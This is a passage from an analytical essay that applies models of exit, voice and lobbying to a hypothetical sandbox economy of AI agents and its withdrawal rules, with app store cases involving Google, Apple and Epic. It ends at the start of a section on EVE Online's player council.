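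If the operator refused the large mobile deployer, it would keep $6 million but lose $18 million when the deployer left. The operator therefore gives in, and the deployer gains $5.4 million after paying for its lobbying. The small mobile deployer can leave just as easily, but the operator would rather keep $200 by refusing than the $100 it expects to earn from the account later. The small deployer foresees this and does not spend $20 on a complaint.

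The trapped deployer is as valuable to the operator as the large mobile one, but its agents might work only with this sandbox's software, or it might have customers it could not find elsewhere. The operator knows this deployer will stay and therefore ignores it. Clark and colleagues conclude that a rule-maker yields only to someone it depends on who can also credibly threaten to leave.

An account's size matters here only because it affects L. If the operator expected to earn $300 from the small account instead of $100, it would give in to a $20 complaint. In practice, small accounts may bring in little once the operator has paid for support and identity checks. A trapped deployer may have more options than the table shows. Clark and colleagues count moving assets or working less in response to a tax as forms of exit, so a deployer that could not profitably leave the sandbox might still credibly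 threaten to trade less in it.

The higher fee brings in $50 million from all participants together, so the operator would not abolish it to keep one deployer worth $18 million. It would, however, grant that deployer an exemption that costs $6 million. If three such deployers threatened to leave together, the operator would risk losing $54 million of future income, which is more than the fee brings in. But it could exempt all three for $18 million and keep charging everyone else. Exit threats by large deployers should therefore lead to exemptions more often than to looser rules for all, unless something prevents the operator from treating deployers differently.

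### Influence that leaves no record

A careful operator would not have raised the large mobile deployer's fee. Clark and colleagues add an earlier step to the game, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit. A government that depends on citizens who can credibly threaten to leave does not take it from them, because it knows it would have to give in or lose them, so the most powerful citizens never need to protest.

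This makes influence hard to measure. Researchers who study an operator's meetings and letters would find the deployers that had to ask, but might miss those whose wishes the operator anticipated. They could not learn much from a deployer's silence either, because it may be content, already be getting what it wants from the operator, or know that it would lose.

With complete information, nobody in the game lobbies in vain. Lobbying fails when a deployer wrongly believes that the operator depends on it. Uncertainty in the other direction can help the weak. If the operator cannot tell whether a large deployer is mobile or trapped, the trapped one can lobby as though it were ready to go. Let p be the probability, in the operator's judgement, that the deployer would really leave. Giving in is worth L to the operator. Refusing is worth 1 for certain, plus L if the deployer stays, or 1 + (1 −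 p)·L on average. The operator should therefore give in if

p > 1/L

With L at 3, a one-in-three chance that the threat is real is enough. An operator can see a deployer's balance and trades inside the sandbox but may know very little about the deployer's outside offers, so trapped deployers have a reason to hide how much they depend on the sandbox.

### People with no way out

In *Taking Voice Seriously*, written fifty years after Hirschman's book, the political scientist Schoppa argues that his colleagues have learned too much from economists. He accepts that exit gives some people power. Clark and colleagues give the example of Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have moved its money abroad. But Schoppa objects that the formal models leave out much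 of politics, including how people come to organise and what a government can learn from their complaints.

He draws on the work of Luis Medina, who studies how collective action begins. A protest will probably succeed with little harm to each participant if nearly everyone joins, but a small one will probably fail and its participants will suffer for it. Whether people join therefore depends on how many others they expect to join, and a shock can change everyone's expectations at once. Medina imagines a dictator who wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can live without water or find a cheaper kind, so no one can escape the problem alone, and everybody knows that the increase affects everybody else too.

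Schoppa adds that people who cannot easily leave a neighbourhood or workplace get to know each other, which makes it easier to organise. They can also succeed without threatening anyone, because a government often does not know how much harm a policy is doing, and early signs of protest may persuade it to stop before a revolt begins. He cites Ahmed and Stasavage's study of agricultural societies, which found that rulers were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to tell how much tax farmers could bear. Even rulers who wanted only revenue had a reason not to ruin the farmers who supplied it.

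Schoppa therefore expects citizens to have the most influence when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. If it is very easy, a government that needs them has to keep them happy. If it is nearly impossible, they organise. In between, leaving is too hard to be a good threat but still tempting enough to weaken collective action. Hirschman's account did not include this drop in influence because he expected less exit to mean more voice, whereas Schoppa's allows for people who stay and say nothing.

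A withdrawal rule is quite likely to put participants in this middle range. If leaving costs 10% of a balance and takes 60 days, many small participants would grumble and stay, or withdraw gradually. If the operator suddenly froze all withdrawals, 100,000 people would have the same grievance at once, and none of them could avoid the freeze by acting alone. Schoppa's argument implies that they would be much more likely to organise against the freeze, despite the free-rider problem that Olson described. The operator might then face more organised opposition to a short emergency freeze than to a permanent fee that cost participants more.

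### Why the models disagree

The disagreement comes mostly from what each model assumes about collective action. Gehlbach gives the members a single cost of organising, w, and assumes that they organise whenever the benefit to the group exceeds it. He calls this the key assumption of his model. It ignores free-riding, but it lets the value of exit affect whether people organise. Clark and colleagues study a single citizen, or a group that has no collective action problem or has already solved it, so nothing in their game affects whether people organise. Schoppa sets out to explain whether people organise, and the cost of leaving is a large part of his explanation.

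Schoppa criticises both earlier models for concluding that voice has no power without exit. The criticism is accurate for Clark and colleagues but too harsh on Gehlbach. In Gehlbach's model, deployers who could get nothing by leaving would still win $35 million if they organised, and nothing if they did not. Gehlbach's formulas also produce a version of Schoppa's gap. As the value of leaving rises from $20 million to $35 million, the deployers stop organising, and their share of the benefit drops from $45 million to $35 million. Their share recovers only when leaving becomes much more attractive.

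The deployers are still better off at $35 million than before, because they no longer pay for a campaign. Someone looking only at the operator's rules would think they were worse off. The trapped deployers' $35 million depends on Gehlbach's assumption that the two sides split the surplus whatever the alternatives are. An operator in Clark and colleagues' game would refuse to bargain, because it would expect the deployers to give up and stay.

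Gehlbach's assumption is fairly reasonable for the five large deployers, who can organise a campaign without a shock to bring them together. Whether the operator gives in will depend on how much it would lose if they left. Schoppa's argument applies better to the thousands of small participants, whose main difficulty is organising at all. Being unable to leave might help them unite, but it would not make the operator more dependent on them. An operator that already knew how much a rule hurt them, and did not care, would learn nothing from their complaints.

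### Evidence from East Germany, Japan and the airlines

East Germany is the best-known case in writing on exit and voice. For decades the government stopped most people from leaving but encouraged some of its loudest critics to move to the West. There was little organised opposition after the Soviet Union crushed an uprising in 1953. Then Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989. Tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary, others held mass protests at home, and by December the government was negotiating with the opposition.

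Clark and colleagues see this as support for their model, since people protested once they had a credible way to leave and the government turned out to depend on them. It fits Gehlbach's theory less well, because a better exit should have made organising less attractive. He suggests that protest had also become less dangerous, as the Soviet Union had not intervened when Poland and Hungary reformed. The leaders may also have grown more afraid of losing people, or the exodus may have shown everyone how weak they were. All of these explanations are plausible, so we can't tell from this case which theory is right.

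Comparisons within a country are more informative. Gehlbach reports a study of East German counties and towns by Pfaff and Kim. Places with more emigration had more protest, but only up to a point. Beyond that, more emigration went with less protest, perhaps because too few potential protesters remained. In an earlier study of policy change in Japan, Schoppa argued for the opposite curve, with reform least likely at moderate levels of exit. The results need not conflict, as Gehlbach points out, because Pfaff and Kim measured protest while Schoppa was explaining reform, and even a great deal of protest can fail to bring reform.

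Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman analysed 4 million tweets to or about US airlines in *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (2021). Customers tweeted more when quality fell, and the increase was greater for airlines that operated a large share of the flights in a market. This fits Hirschman's expectation that people with fewer alternatives complain more. Gans and colleagues explain this pattern as part of a relational contract, an unwritten bargain in which customers complain instead of leaving and the airline has a reason to respond because it wants to keep their business.

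The study gives some support to the idea that voice matters in markets as well as in politics. But a tweet takes a few seconds and often concerns the sender's own trip, so it is weak evidence of whether customers would organise to change a company's rules. Passengers may also be worth more to a dominant airline than to other airlines. If so, they might complain more because they expect the airline to care, rather than because they lack alternatives. Gehlbach and Schoppa would emphasise the lack of alternatives, while Clark and colleagues would emphasise the airline's dependence on its passengers, and a count of tweets cannot distinguish between these explanations.

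The wider literature has similar gaps. *Exit, voice and loyalty* (Dowding, John and colleagues, 2000) reviewed three decades of research and found the results "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive Hirschman's idea was. It attributed this to researchers lumping together different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty. The publisher of Dowding and John's *Exits, Voices and Social Investment* (2012) describes the book as the first thorough empirical study of Hirschman's claims about public services, more than forty years after he made them. None of this work concerns withdrawal rules or AI agents, so it gives only modest support to any prediction about a sandbox.

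In *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, Dowding and John usefully separate three kinds of exit: moving to another area, switching to a private provider, and switching between public providers. They also distinguish private complaints from voting and collective action. A deployer likewise has several ways to leave. It can withdraw its balance, send its new agents to a rival sandbox, or keep its money in place and stop trading. A strict withdrawal rule blocks only the first. A deployer with $120 million locked inside could still take its future business elsewhere, and an operator that depends on trading fees would have to take that threat seriously.

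## What changes as the value inside the sandbox grows?

Under a withdrawal cap of $2 million a month, a deployer with $120 million inside a sandbox would need five years to take it all out. If it had planned to bring in another $40 million next year, it could cancel that plan today. Models of exit and voice usually give a participant a single value for leaving, but this deployer can withhold new money much faster than it can withdraw what is already inside. The ratio of planned new money to money already inside changes as the sandbox grows.

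### Withdrawing, holding back and moving

Withdrawing, holding back and moving each cost the operator something different.

| Kind of exit | What the deployer does | What makes it hard | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing | Turns value already inside into outside money | The withdrawal rule | The balance and the trade it paid for |
| Holding back | Brings in no more money or agents | The profit it gives up | Growth and future fees |
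| Moving | Sends its agents to work under another operator | Customers, ratings and software that do not carry over | Current fees, even if the balance stays behind |

Moving also requires another operator to move to. If operators competed for deployers, they would have a reason to offer looser withdrawal rules than they would choose without competition.

Separating these kinds of exit settles part of the disagreement between Gehlbach's model and the game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. In the earlier example of that game, a large deployer would have lost $9 million by leaving, so the operator ignored it and kept the $6 million it had taken through a higher exit fee. That calculation treats leaving as all or nothing. Suppose instead that the deployer keeps its existing balance in the sandbox but places the new $40 million elsewhere, where it earns $1 million more. Its threat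 to withhold the new money is credible because it gains by doing so. If the operator had expected to earn $9 million from that money, it gives in, because refusing would lose it more than the $6 million it would keep. Clark and colleagues allow for this, because they count a citizen's continued investment as part of the citizen's value to a government.

Gehlbach's model leads to a similar conclusion by different reasoning. The two sides divide what they gain by staying together, and in a sandbox much of that gain would be future business. In both models, therefore, a deployer that still has money to bring in has some influence, even if its balance is locked. The models still give different results for small participants who cannot withdraw money, hold back new money or move to another operator, such as someone with $4,000 inside, nothing to add, and a rating that no other operator recognises.

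This reconciliation is an inference, but an outsider could test it by comparing two deployers that have equally large locked balances when only one deployer is still expanding. If the operator makes concessions only to the expanding deployer, new money probably explains them. If it treats both alike, holding back new money matters less than the argument suggests.

### Do investors stay away when they cannot get out?

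Capital controls provide some evidence. Laban and Larrain (1997), in *Can a Liberalization of Capital Outflows Increase Net Capital Inflows?*, asked why several countries attracted more foreign money after they made it easier to take money out. They argue that requiring money to stay for a minimum period makes an investment hard to reverse, so investors who fear a future tax prefer to wait before investing.

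A hypothetical deployer has $100 to invest for two years. The money would earn 5% a year outside the sandbox and 12% a year inside, but there is a 50% chance that the operator will impose a charge that turns the second year's gain inside the sandbox into a 10% loss.

- If the deployer goes in now and cannot leave for two years, it ends up with $113.12 on average.
- If it waits a year and goes in only if there is no charge, it ends up with $113.93.
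- If it goes in now and can leave after a year, it ends up with $121.52.

The deployer waits under the strict rule and invests at once under the looser one, although the chance of a charge is the same.

Spain removed most of its limits on residents' investment abroad between December 1989 and the end of 1990. Net capital inflows rose from $9–10 billion in 1987–88 to more than $14.5 billion in 1989–90 and $30 billion in 1991. In March 1993 Chile cut the minimum stay for foreign investment from three years to one, and net inflows grew from $2.8 billion that year to $4.5 billion the next. Thailand also loosened its rules but saw no such surge. Laban and Larrain call this suggestive evidence that loosening controls increases inflows. But governments tended to loosen controls when inflows were already large, and Chile's economic reforms and high interest rates also attracted investors.

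*Capital Controls, Liberalizations, and Foreign Direct Investment* (Desai, Foley and Hines, 2004) uses better data, covering the foreign affiliates of American multinationals from 1982 to 1997. It compares affiliates of the same parent company in countries with and without capital controls. Affiliates were 13–16% smaller where controls applied, and the difference disappeared when countries lifted them. Some of the gap may reflect whatever trouble led countries to impose the controls.

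Desai and colleagues also found that companies worked around the controls. Affiliates in these countries reported profit rates 4.7% lower, partly because their parents shifted profits elsewhere through trade within the company. A deployer with agents on both sides of a sandbox's boundary could do the same by having an inside agent overpay an outside one. Its balance would then overstate how trapped it is, and the withdrawal rule would mainly bind deployers with no business outside.

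Easier withdrawals can attract new deposits, which gives operators an honest reason to loosen a rule and makes capture harder to prove. The scope of the change might help distinguish the motives. An operator that wants growth can promise easier withdrawals for new deposits only. Deployers with large old balances gain little from that and would press for a change that covers all deposits. If the operator frees old balances as well, without a reason connected to growth or safety, those deployers' influence becomes a more likely explanation.

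### When does it pay to organise?

Gehlbach's condition for organising is easy to put in money. Let V be what the operator and a group of deployers earn together in a year if the deployers stay, and let the other quantities be amounts of money too. The deployers organise if

W < (V − QC − QL)/2

The table applies this to a young sandbox and to two versions of it after it has grown. All amounts are hypothetical and in millions of dollars.

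| | Young | Ten times larger | Ten times larger and harder to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint earnings (V) | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deployers' value of leaving (QC) | 60 | 600 | 200 |
| Operator's earnings without them (QL) | 30 | 300 | 100 |
| Cost of organising (W) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from organising | 5 | 50 | 350 |
| What the deployers do | Stay silent | Organise | Organise |
| Deployers' share before costs | 60 | 650 | 550 |

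In the young sandbox, organising would cost the deployers $10 million and gain them $5 million, so they accept $60 million, which is what they could get elsewhere. If a campaign costs no more in a large sandbox than in a small one, growth alone is enough to change this. With the young sandbox's proportions, lobbying starts to pay once joint earnings pass $200 million. If the cost instead rose to $100 million along with everything else, deployers who could leave easily would still not organise, and only those in the last column would.

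As the sandbox grows, the value of leaving could well fall behind the value inside. Under a withdrawal cap of $2 million a month, a deployer with $10 million needs five months to take it all out, and one with $120 million needs five years. Deployers also build up ratings and regular customers that they cannot take with them. It is less certain how much the operator could make without these deployers. If it had grown by attracting thousands of other participants and could make $700 million without them, the deployers would gain only $50 million by organising and end up with $250 million.

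Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, described a similar pattern among countries. He argued that owners of capital in the largest countries feel they have nowhere else to go, so they work hard to influence public opinion and policy, while those in small countries can move their money. He thought this model was right in a surprising number of respects, though it failed to explain some successful small states. A young sandbox resembles a small country next to a very large one. If it became the main market for agents' work, it would be more like a large country, and its deployers would have to argue for what they wanted.

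An operator can therefore set a strict rule early, while there is little organised opposition. Tomašev and colleagues also want guardrails in place in advance, but their reason is that agents act too fast for people to supervise them in real time. However, a strict early rule may also keep new money out and so slow growth.

The prediction is that deployers will start lobbying together once the sandbox holds enough value, and will start sooner where balances are harder to withdraw. It would be wrong if deployers campaigned together from the first months, when little was at stake, or if lobbying grew just as fast in sandboxes with free withdrawal. A lack of joint lobbying in a large sandbox where balances can't be withdrawn would also count against it, unless the deployers had failed to agree on who should pay.

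### When the prize is the power to leave

A looser withdrawal rule raises QC, which determines how well the deployers do in the next round. In most lobbying, what a group wins has no effect on its ability to leave. A butter subsidy, for example, does not help a producer leave the country. Gehlbach lets leaders reduce the value of exit before members organise, but he does not model members who bargain to raise it, so the following calculations extend his formula by inference.

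Suppose the deployers in the last column organise, receive $550 million, and take part of it as a higher cap, which raises their value of leaving from $200 million to $600 million. The table shows this step and two more.

| Value of leaving (QC) | Share if silent | Share if organised | Gain from organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 550 | 350 |
| 600 | 600 | 750 | 150 |
| 800 | 800 | 850 | 50 |
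| 880 | 880 | 890 | 10 |

Each win strengthens the deployers' position for the next. After the first, they would receive $600 million without lobbying, which is more than they got by lobbying before. But organising now adds only $150 million instead of $350 million, because the operator already has to match what they could get by leaving. Once they receive $880 million, organising again would gain them only the $10 million it costs, so they have no reason to continue. The operator is left with about $120 million, compared with the $100 million it could make without them.

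Wins do not always lead this far. Suppose each dollar the deployers gain raises the value of leaving by k dollars. If k is 0.5, the first gain of $350 million raises the value of leaving to $375 million. The next bargain gives the deployers $637.5 million, the one after that about $659 million, and their share settles near $667 million. If k is 1 or more, the concessions continue until lobbying no longer pays.

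The type of concession deployers ask for therefore matters as much as its size. A cut in trading fees benefits only deployers that stay, so k is close to zero. A higher withdrawal cap can release balances that took years to build up, so k could easily be above 1. An operator that anticipated this would offer lower trading fees but refuse to raise the withdrawal cap.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, solved a similar problem in international relations, with players who do look ahead. Two states bargain repeatedly over territory. In each round, one proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Gaining land makes a state more likely to win a later war, so every concession weakens the side that makes it.

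Fearon found that war never happens if power changes smoothly with territory. Land changes hands in slices small enough that the side giving them up never prefers to fight. In his simplest case, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the side that makes the proposals gains c(1 − δ)² in each round. Here c is the other side's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much that side values the next round compared with this one. If c is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, each slice is 0.2% of the territory, and the proposing side needs about 250 rounds to go from holding half of it to holding all of it.

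The long-run result depends on how strongly territory affects power. If a small gain in territory greatly improves a state's odds, the state that starts out larger eliminates or nearly eliminates the smaller one. If it makes little difference, almost any starting point leads to a stable division. In the sandbox, k plays much the same role.

In Fearon's exception, crossing a river would give one state a sudden jump in strength, so the other may prefer to fight at once. Similarly, an operator might rather lose its large deployers than agree to abolish the withdrawal cap altogether, since it would then have little left to bargain with. Large deployers can therefore be expected to ask for a long series of modest increases, each making the next easier to get. A single jump from a strict cap to none would not fit this prediction.

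The decline in lobbying is harder to interpret, because deployers also stop lobbying when they give up. If withdrawal terms stay loose or loosen further as lobbying declines, deployers are probably getting what they want without asking. If the terms tighten again, deployers have lost influence. The prediction would be wrong if deployers kept spending more after each win in a sandbox of constant size.

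Easier withdrawals could bring in new money, which would offset some of the operator's loss. In the example, raising QC from $200 million to $600 million reduces the operator's share from $450 million to $250 million. Joint earnings would have to rise from $1,000 million to $1,400 million to restore that share. If the effect that Desai and colleagues measured carried over exactly, lifting the rule would raise joint earnings by at most about 19%, which would give the operator $345 million. The operator would do better to refuse, or to loosen the rule only a little.

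### What easier exit does to everyone else

Other participants, not just large deployers, have good reason to want easy withdrawals. Hirschman recounts how Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, which let merchants move wealth abroad without a trace, because rulers could no longer seize that wealth at will. Adam Smith thought that owners of capital would leave a country that taxed them oppressively, and that the country would lose the industry their capital supported. Free withdrawal would similarly protect participants from an operator that raised its fees without limit or confiscated balances.

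By the 1970s Hirschman was less enthusiastic. Owners often moved money out of countries that planned to tax the rich or share the gains of growth more evenly, and the threat of such moves could block a reform that most people wanted. An operator that tried to charge holders of large balances for a crisis reserve might meet the same resistance.

He also compared two governments that lost many people to emigration in the 1950s. Ireland adopted a national economic plan in 1958 to give people a reason to stay, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. An operator that fears withdrawals can likewise improve what it offers or tighten the rule. Tightening the rule works less well for an operator than the Wall did for East Germany, because no rule can make deployers bring in new money.

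In *Valuing Exit Options*, Bednar (2006) identified a drawback of exit that bargaining models overlook. She studied federations, whose members all gain when everyone keeps the common rules but are each tempted to cheat a little. Members cannot observe cheating exactly. When the signs of it pass some threshold, they all punish each other by complying less for a while, which hurts everyone. In her basic model, the amount of cheating is inversely proportional to the severity of the punishment, so halving the severity doubles the cheating.

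An exit option weakens this system because a member can leave when the punishment starts. For example, membership in a consortium that runs a sandbox might be worth $100 million to each company when the rules work well, but only $60 million once a punishment begins. Milder penalties could raise the $60 million to $75 million at most, because beyond that point the extra cheating would cost members more than they save from the lighter punishment.

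| What a member could get by leaving | What happens |
|---|---|
| Less than $60 million | Nobody would leave, and the rules work as before |
| $60–75 million | The consortium softens its penalties, cheating increases, and every member is worse off |
| $75–100 million | The consortium cannot hold together, although each member would earn more in one that worked |
| More than $100 million | Members leave and are better off |

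Bednar concludes that members whose best alternative is worse than a thriving union should agree to make exit as costly as possible. A sandbox might need to do the same so that deployers pay into a shared reserve or leave their money in place during a freeze. A higher withdrawal cap could move the largest deployers from the first row of the table to the second or third, and the other members would then hesitate to punish them.

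The members in Bednar's model all lose from a middling exit option because they are identical, but large deployers that bargain with an operator may not. Suppose the higher cap raises the deployers' value of leaving to $600 million, as before, but weaker discipline reduces joint earnings from $1,000 million to $800 million. By Gehlbach's formula, the deployers still receive $650 million, more than the $550 million they received at first, while the operator's share falls from $450 million to $150 million. The deployers would therefore have a reason to ask for the higher cap even if they knew how much it would reduce joint earnings.

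This combination of the two models is again an inference. It would gain support if a sandbox loosened its withdrawal rule and then began to excuse violations by deployers that could now leave easily, and violations increased. Unchanged penalties and compliance would count against it, though they might also stay the same where courts enforce the rules and members do not have to punish each other.

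## Have private operators bent their rules for their largest participants?

Google and Apple have repeatedly bent their app store rules for large developers, giving them terms that small ones could not get. The public learned the details through lawsuits and a congressional inquiry. Other private operators let participants vote. Players of the online game EVE Online elect a council to advise the company that runs it, and large alliances have won many of the seats. In some blockchain protocols, anyone with enough money can buy the votes. These cases are evidence about how large participants gain influence, but none concerns a withdrawal rule designed to protect an outside economy.

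### Paying game developers to stay

An app store's commission works much like an exit fee. If a customer spends $10 in an app and the store takes 30%, the developer receives $7. Unlike a sandbox's withdrawal rule, the commission exists to earn money for the operator, and a discount for one developer does not put outsiders at risk.

Android, Google's operating system for phones, allows app stores other than Google's Play Store. In 2018 Epic Games tried to bypass the Play Store by offering its game Fortnite on its own website and in Samsung's store. Installing the game from the website took more than 15 steps, including warnings that the software could harm the phone, and 35% of the people who started gave up after seeing the warnings. These figures come from *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (McKeown, 2025), the federal appeals court opinion that upheld Epic's later victory over Google.

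Google feared that Fortnite would make another store look legitimate and cause "contagion", with other developers leaving too. It responded with Project Hug, a series of agreements with 22 leading game developers. According to McKeown, the developers received cash and other benefits for not launching on any rival Android store.

A large developer can be worth far more to an operator than the fees it pays, because other developers may follow if it leaves. A small developer's departure would not have this effect. Suppose a large developer's games bring in $50 million a year in commissions, and there is a one-in-four chance that its departure would lead others who bring in $400 million a year to leave too. The operator would lose $150 million a year on average, three times what it earns from the developer itself.

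The largest known agreement was with Activision Blizzard, which publishes Call of Duty. In October 2019 Activision told Google that it might start its own store, depending on whether it could "find the right deal/solution with Google", according to Epic's complaint, as quoted by WRAL TechWire. Three months later Google agreed to pay Activision about $360 million over three years. Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, got about $30 million for one year, according to Reuters' *Google struck $360-million Activision deal to block rival app store, lawsuit says* (2022).

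Google disputed that it had paid so much only to prevent a rival store. *A big part of Google's big spend on Activision Blizzard was about cloud* (2023), a post on The Verge, describes an internal document showing that Google also expected Activision to commit $200 million to its cloud service. The document lists Activision's obligations as simultaneous release and equal content and quality. Those terms would stop Activision from giving a rival store an exclusive game, but would not keep it off rival stores altogether. Even so, the agreement protected the Play Store from the loss Google feared most, and the timing suggests that Activision's talk of leaving helped the company get paid.

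Small developers received none of this money and still paid the standard 30%. Project Hug probably also hurt them, because a rival store without popular games has trouble attracting users, and without rivals Google had less reason to lower its fees. By 2020 the Play Store accounted for 95% of Android downloads in the United States. Project Hug was one cause, along with the warnings, the Play Store's huge catalogue, and contracts with phone makers.

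### Private rates for Spotify and Amazon

Google charged Spotify less than its usual subscription fee of 15%, or $1.50 on a $10 monthly payment. A Google executive testified in 2023 that Spotify paid nothing when a subscriber used Spotify's own payment system and 4%, or 40 cents, when the subscriber used Google's. Each company also put $50 million into a joint "success fund", according to The Verge's *Why Google wanted to keep Spotify numbers secret* (2023).

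MediaPost's *Google Allegedly Allowed Spotify To Bypass Play Store Fees* reported that the executive, Don Harrison, called the agreement "bespoke" and justified it by Spotify's "unprecedented" popularity. Android phones would be less attractive if the leading music service worked badly on them. Spotify therefore had leverage even if it never threatened to remove its app.

Google fought to keep the rates out of the public record. It argued that other developers might use them to demand better terms, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *Spotify's Google Play Store Deal*. This secrecy meant that small developers could not know to ask for a lower rate.

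In 2016, Apple negotiated an exception to its App Store fees with Amazon. Apple normally took 30% of a subscription in its first year and 15% afterwards. Amazon paid 15% from the start on customers who signed up for Prime Video through the app, and nothing on those who had already subscribed elsewhere. On a $10 monthly subscription, the lower rate saved Amazon $18 per new customer in the first year. Jeff Bezos and the Apple executive Eddy Cue settled the terms directly, according to emails described in Bloomberg's *Apple Halved App Store Fee to Get Amazon Prime Video on Devices*.

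Amazon had leverage because it had held Prime Video back from Apple TV, Apple's box for television sets. Cult of Mac noted that it was one of the last major streaming services missing from the device. In return for the lower fee, Apple got the app and its integration with the Siri voice assistant. The emails became public in July 2020 through a congressional hearing at which Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told lawmakers, "We treat every developer the same."

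Apple could argue that it later offered comparable terms to other video services that integrated with its features. But that program was limited to video services and came several years after Amazon had secured its exception.

Epic asked Apple for an exception that same summer, and Apple refused. On 30 June 2020 Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, asked to use the company's own payment system and to run a competing store on iPhones. He wrote that he hoped Apple would offer the same to everyone, but later admitted under oath that he would have accepted a deal for Epic alone.

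Apple's different treatment of Amazon and Epic fits the theory that an operator yields to a participant that it needs and that can stay away. Amazon had not yet brought its service to Apple TV. Epic was already on the iPhone, and its managers regarded access to Apple's customers as vital. But Epic also asked for much more. Amazon accepted a 15% commission, whereas Epic offered Apple nothing and wanted to compete with its store. Apple might have refused Epic's terms from any developer.

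### A coalition with one main founder

Epic had already planned what to do if Apple refused. In August 2020 it activated hidden code in Fortnite that let players bypass Apple's and Google's payment systems. Both companies removed the game, and Epic sued them. The following month the Coalition for App Fairness launched publicly with 13 founding members, including Epic, Spotify and Match Group, which owns dating apps.

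Epic created the coalition as part of its campaign and hired a consultant to help find a reason for it to exist, "either organic or manufactured". It kept the group secret until after it activated the code. This is close to what Olson expected of a privileged group, because a cut in commissions would help every developer, but Epic had the money and the motive to start the coalition.

At least one small developer saw the benefit of leaving the work to others. Marco Arment, an independent programmer quoted by Tsai (2020), did not expect to join the Coalition for App Fairness because he disliked having others speak for him, but he was glad that big companies were forming a "stronger counterforce". Small companies had for years avoided criticising Apple and Google because they feared retaliation, according to a New York Times report summarised in ETCentric's *App Developers Team to Oppose Apple,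 Google Store Rules* (2020). The coalition is open to companies of any size and has grown to 80 members, according to its *CAF Statement on Apple Violating Injunction in Antitrust Case*.

McKeown records that seven months after Epic sued, Google introduced programs that cut its fee to 15% in limited circumstances. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit or the coalition caused the cut, since regulators were also examining both stores. But Google made the reduction a published rule rather than a private contract, so small developers could benefit from it without negotiating.

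Spotify's 2022 agreement with Google looks like an operator exempting a member of the opposing camp. Spotify had initially supported Epic, according to Engadget's *Spotify reportedly struck a special deal with Google that let it skip*, and then joined the Google program that gave it special rates. Despite this exemption, Spotify joined Meta and Match Group in April 2025 to launch a second group, the Coalition for a Competitive Mobile Experience, to lobby American lawmakers and antitrust officials about both Apple and Google.

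The new coalition's members wanted different things. *Meta, app makers launch Washington lobby to fight Apple and Google* (Birnbaum, 2025) reports that Meta wanted app stores to verify users' ages, which would spare apps the cost and the risk of lawsuits, while the watchmaker Garmin cared more about making its devices work with iPhones and Android phones. They joined forces because they shared Apple and Google as opponents, and they took their complaints to governments because the two companies could ignore complaints more easily than a law.

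### How the courts changed the rules

Other developers, consumers and state attorneys general also sued Google, but all of them settled and only Epic went to trial. In December 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google had broken antitrust law. In October 2024 Judge James Donato banned Google from paying developers to launch first or only on the Play Store, which outlawed the main feature of Project Hug. He also required Google to carry rival stores inside the Play Store and give them access to its catalogue of apps. After Google lost its appeal in July 2025, Sweeney contacted the company about a settlement.

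Epic and Google's proposal would have replaced the two requirements about rival stores with a program for "registered" stores outside the Play Store. It would also have capped some commissions at 9% or 20%, and would have applied worldwide for six years, whereas Donato's order covers only the United States for three. At a hearing in January 2026, Donato disclosed that Epic would spend $800 million on Google services over those six years. He asked whether this was a "sweetheart deal" that helped the two companies at other developers' expense, according to Bloomberg's *Google antitrust accord over its app store meets skeptical judge* (2026).

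Sweeney replied that Epic was paying Google as part of the settlement, not being paid to drop its case. Other developers would have gained from the fee caps, especially outside the United States. But they would have lost the rules meant to help rival stores grow, and they had no part in the negotiation. Tsai (2026) notes in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* that Nancy Rose, an economist Donato had asked for advice, doubted that the new terms would let competitors overcome the Play Store's advantage in time.

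The companies withdrew the proposal in July 2026, and Google began to carry rival stores in the American Play Store on 22 July. Those stores automatically get access to developers' apps unless the developers opt out, and each store pays Google $5,000 a year for reviews (Siddiqui, *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*, 2026). Google kept some of the settlement's other changes. In June, it had begun introducing new fees and alternative payment options in major markets (iClarified, *Google Opens Play Store to Alternative Payments Under Epic Settlement*, 2026).

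Google could still make a rival store hard to find. At a hearing on 13 August, Epic's lawyer searched the Play Store for "store for apps" and got Walmart. Installing a rival store also took an extra tap. Judge Donato gave Google a week to remove such obstacles (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*). It took a well-funded opponent to show the judge how an operator can comply with a rule that lets users leave and still discourage them from leaving.

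Large developers may also decide whether the remedy works. The technology writer John Gruber, quoted by Tsai, guessed that all of them would opt out of the rival stores, with games as a possible exception. If he is right, those stores would lack some of the most popular apps. Project Hug was meant to have much the same effect, but this time Google would get it without paying. Donato's order expires in November 2027, which gives the stores little time to become established.

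Apple won most of its case against Epic, but the court ordered it to let developers direct customers to other ways to pay. In 2025 a judge held Apple in contempt for failing to comply. An appeals court reversed part of that ruling in December but kept the order in force (Smith 2025, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*). In May 2026 Apple asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Apple 2026). In Britain, Google agreed to pay £260 million to settle a claim on behalf of app developers for more than £1 billion, according to Law360's *Google To Pay £260M To End UK Play Store Collective Action*.

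These cases show that small developers can benefit when a large one fights in public, but that the benefit depends heavily on the large developer's choices. Epic would have taken a private deal in 2020, and in 2025 it was willing to give up a remedy that might have helped smaller developers. The judge could stop the second deal only because it required a change to his order.

### An elected council in EVE Online

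EVE Online is a science-fiction game in which thousands of players form alliances, fight over territory and trade ships and materials. In February 2007 CCP, the Icelandic company that has run the game since 2003, admitted that one of its developers had given himself rare and valuable blueprints. The developer played under another name and belonged to Band of Brothers, then among the game's most powerful alliances. A rival player had exposed him.

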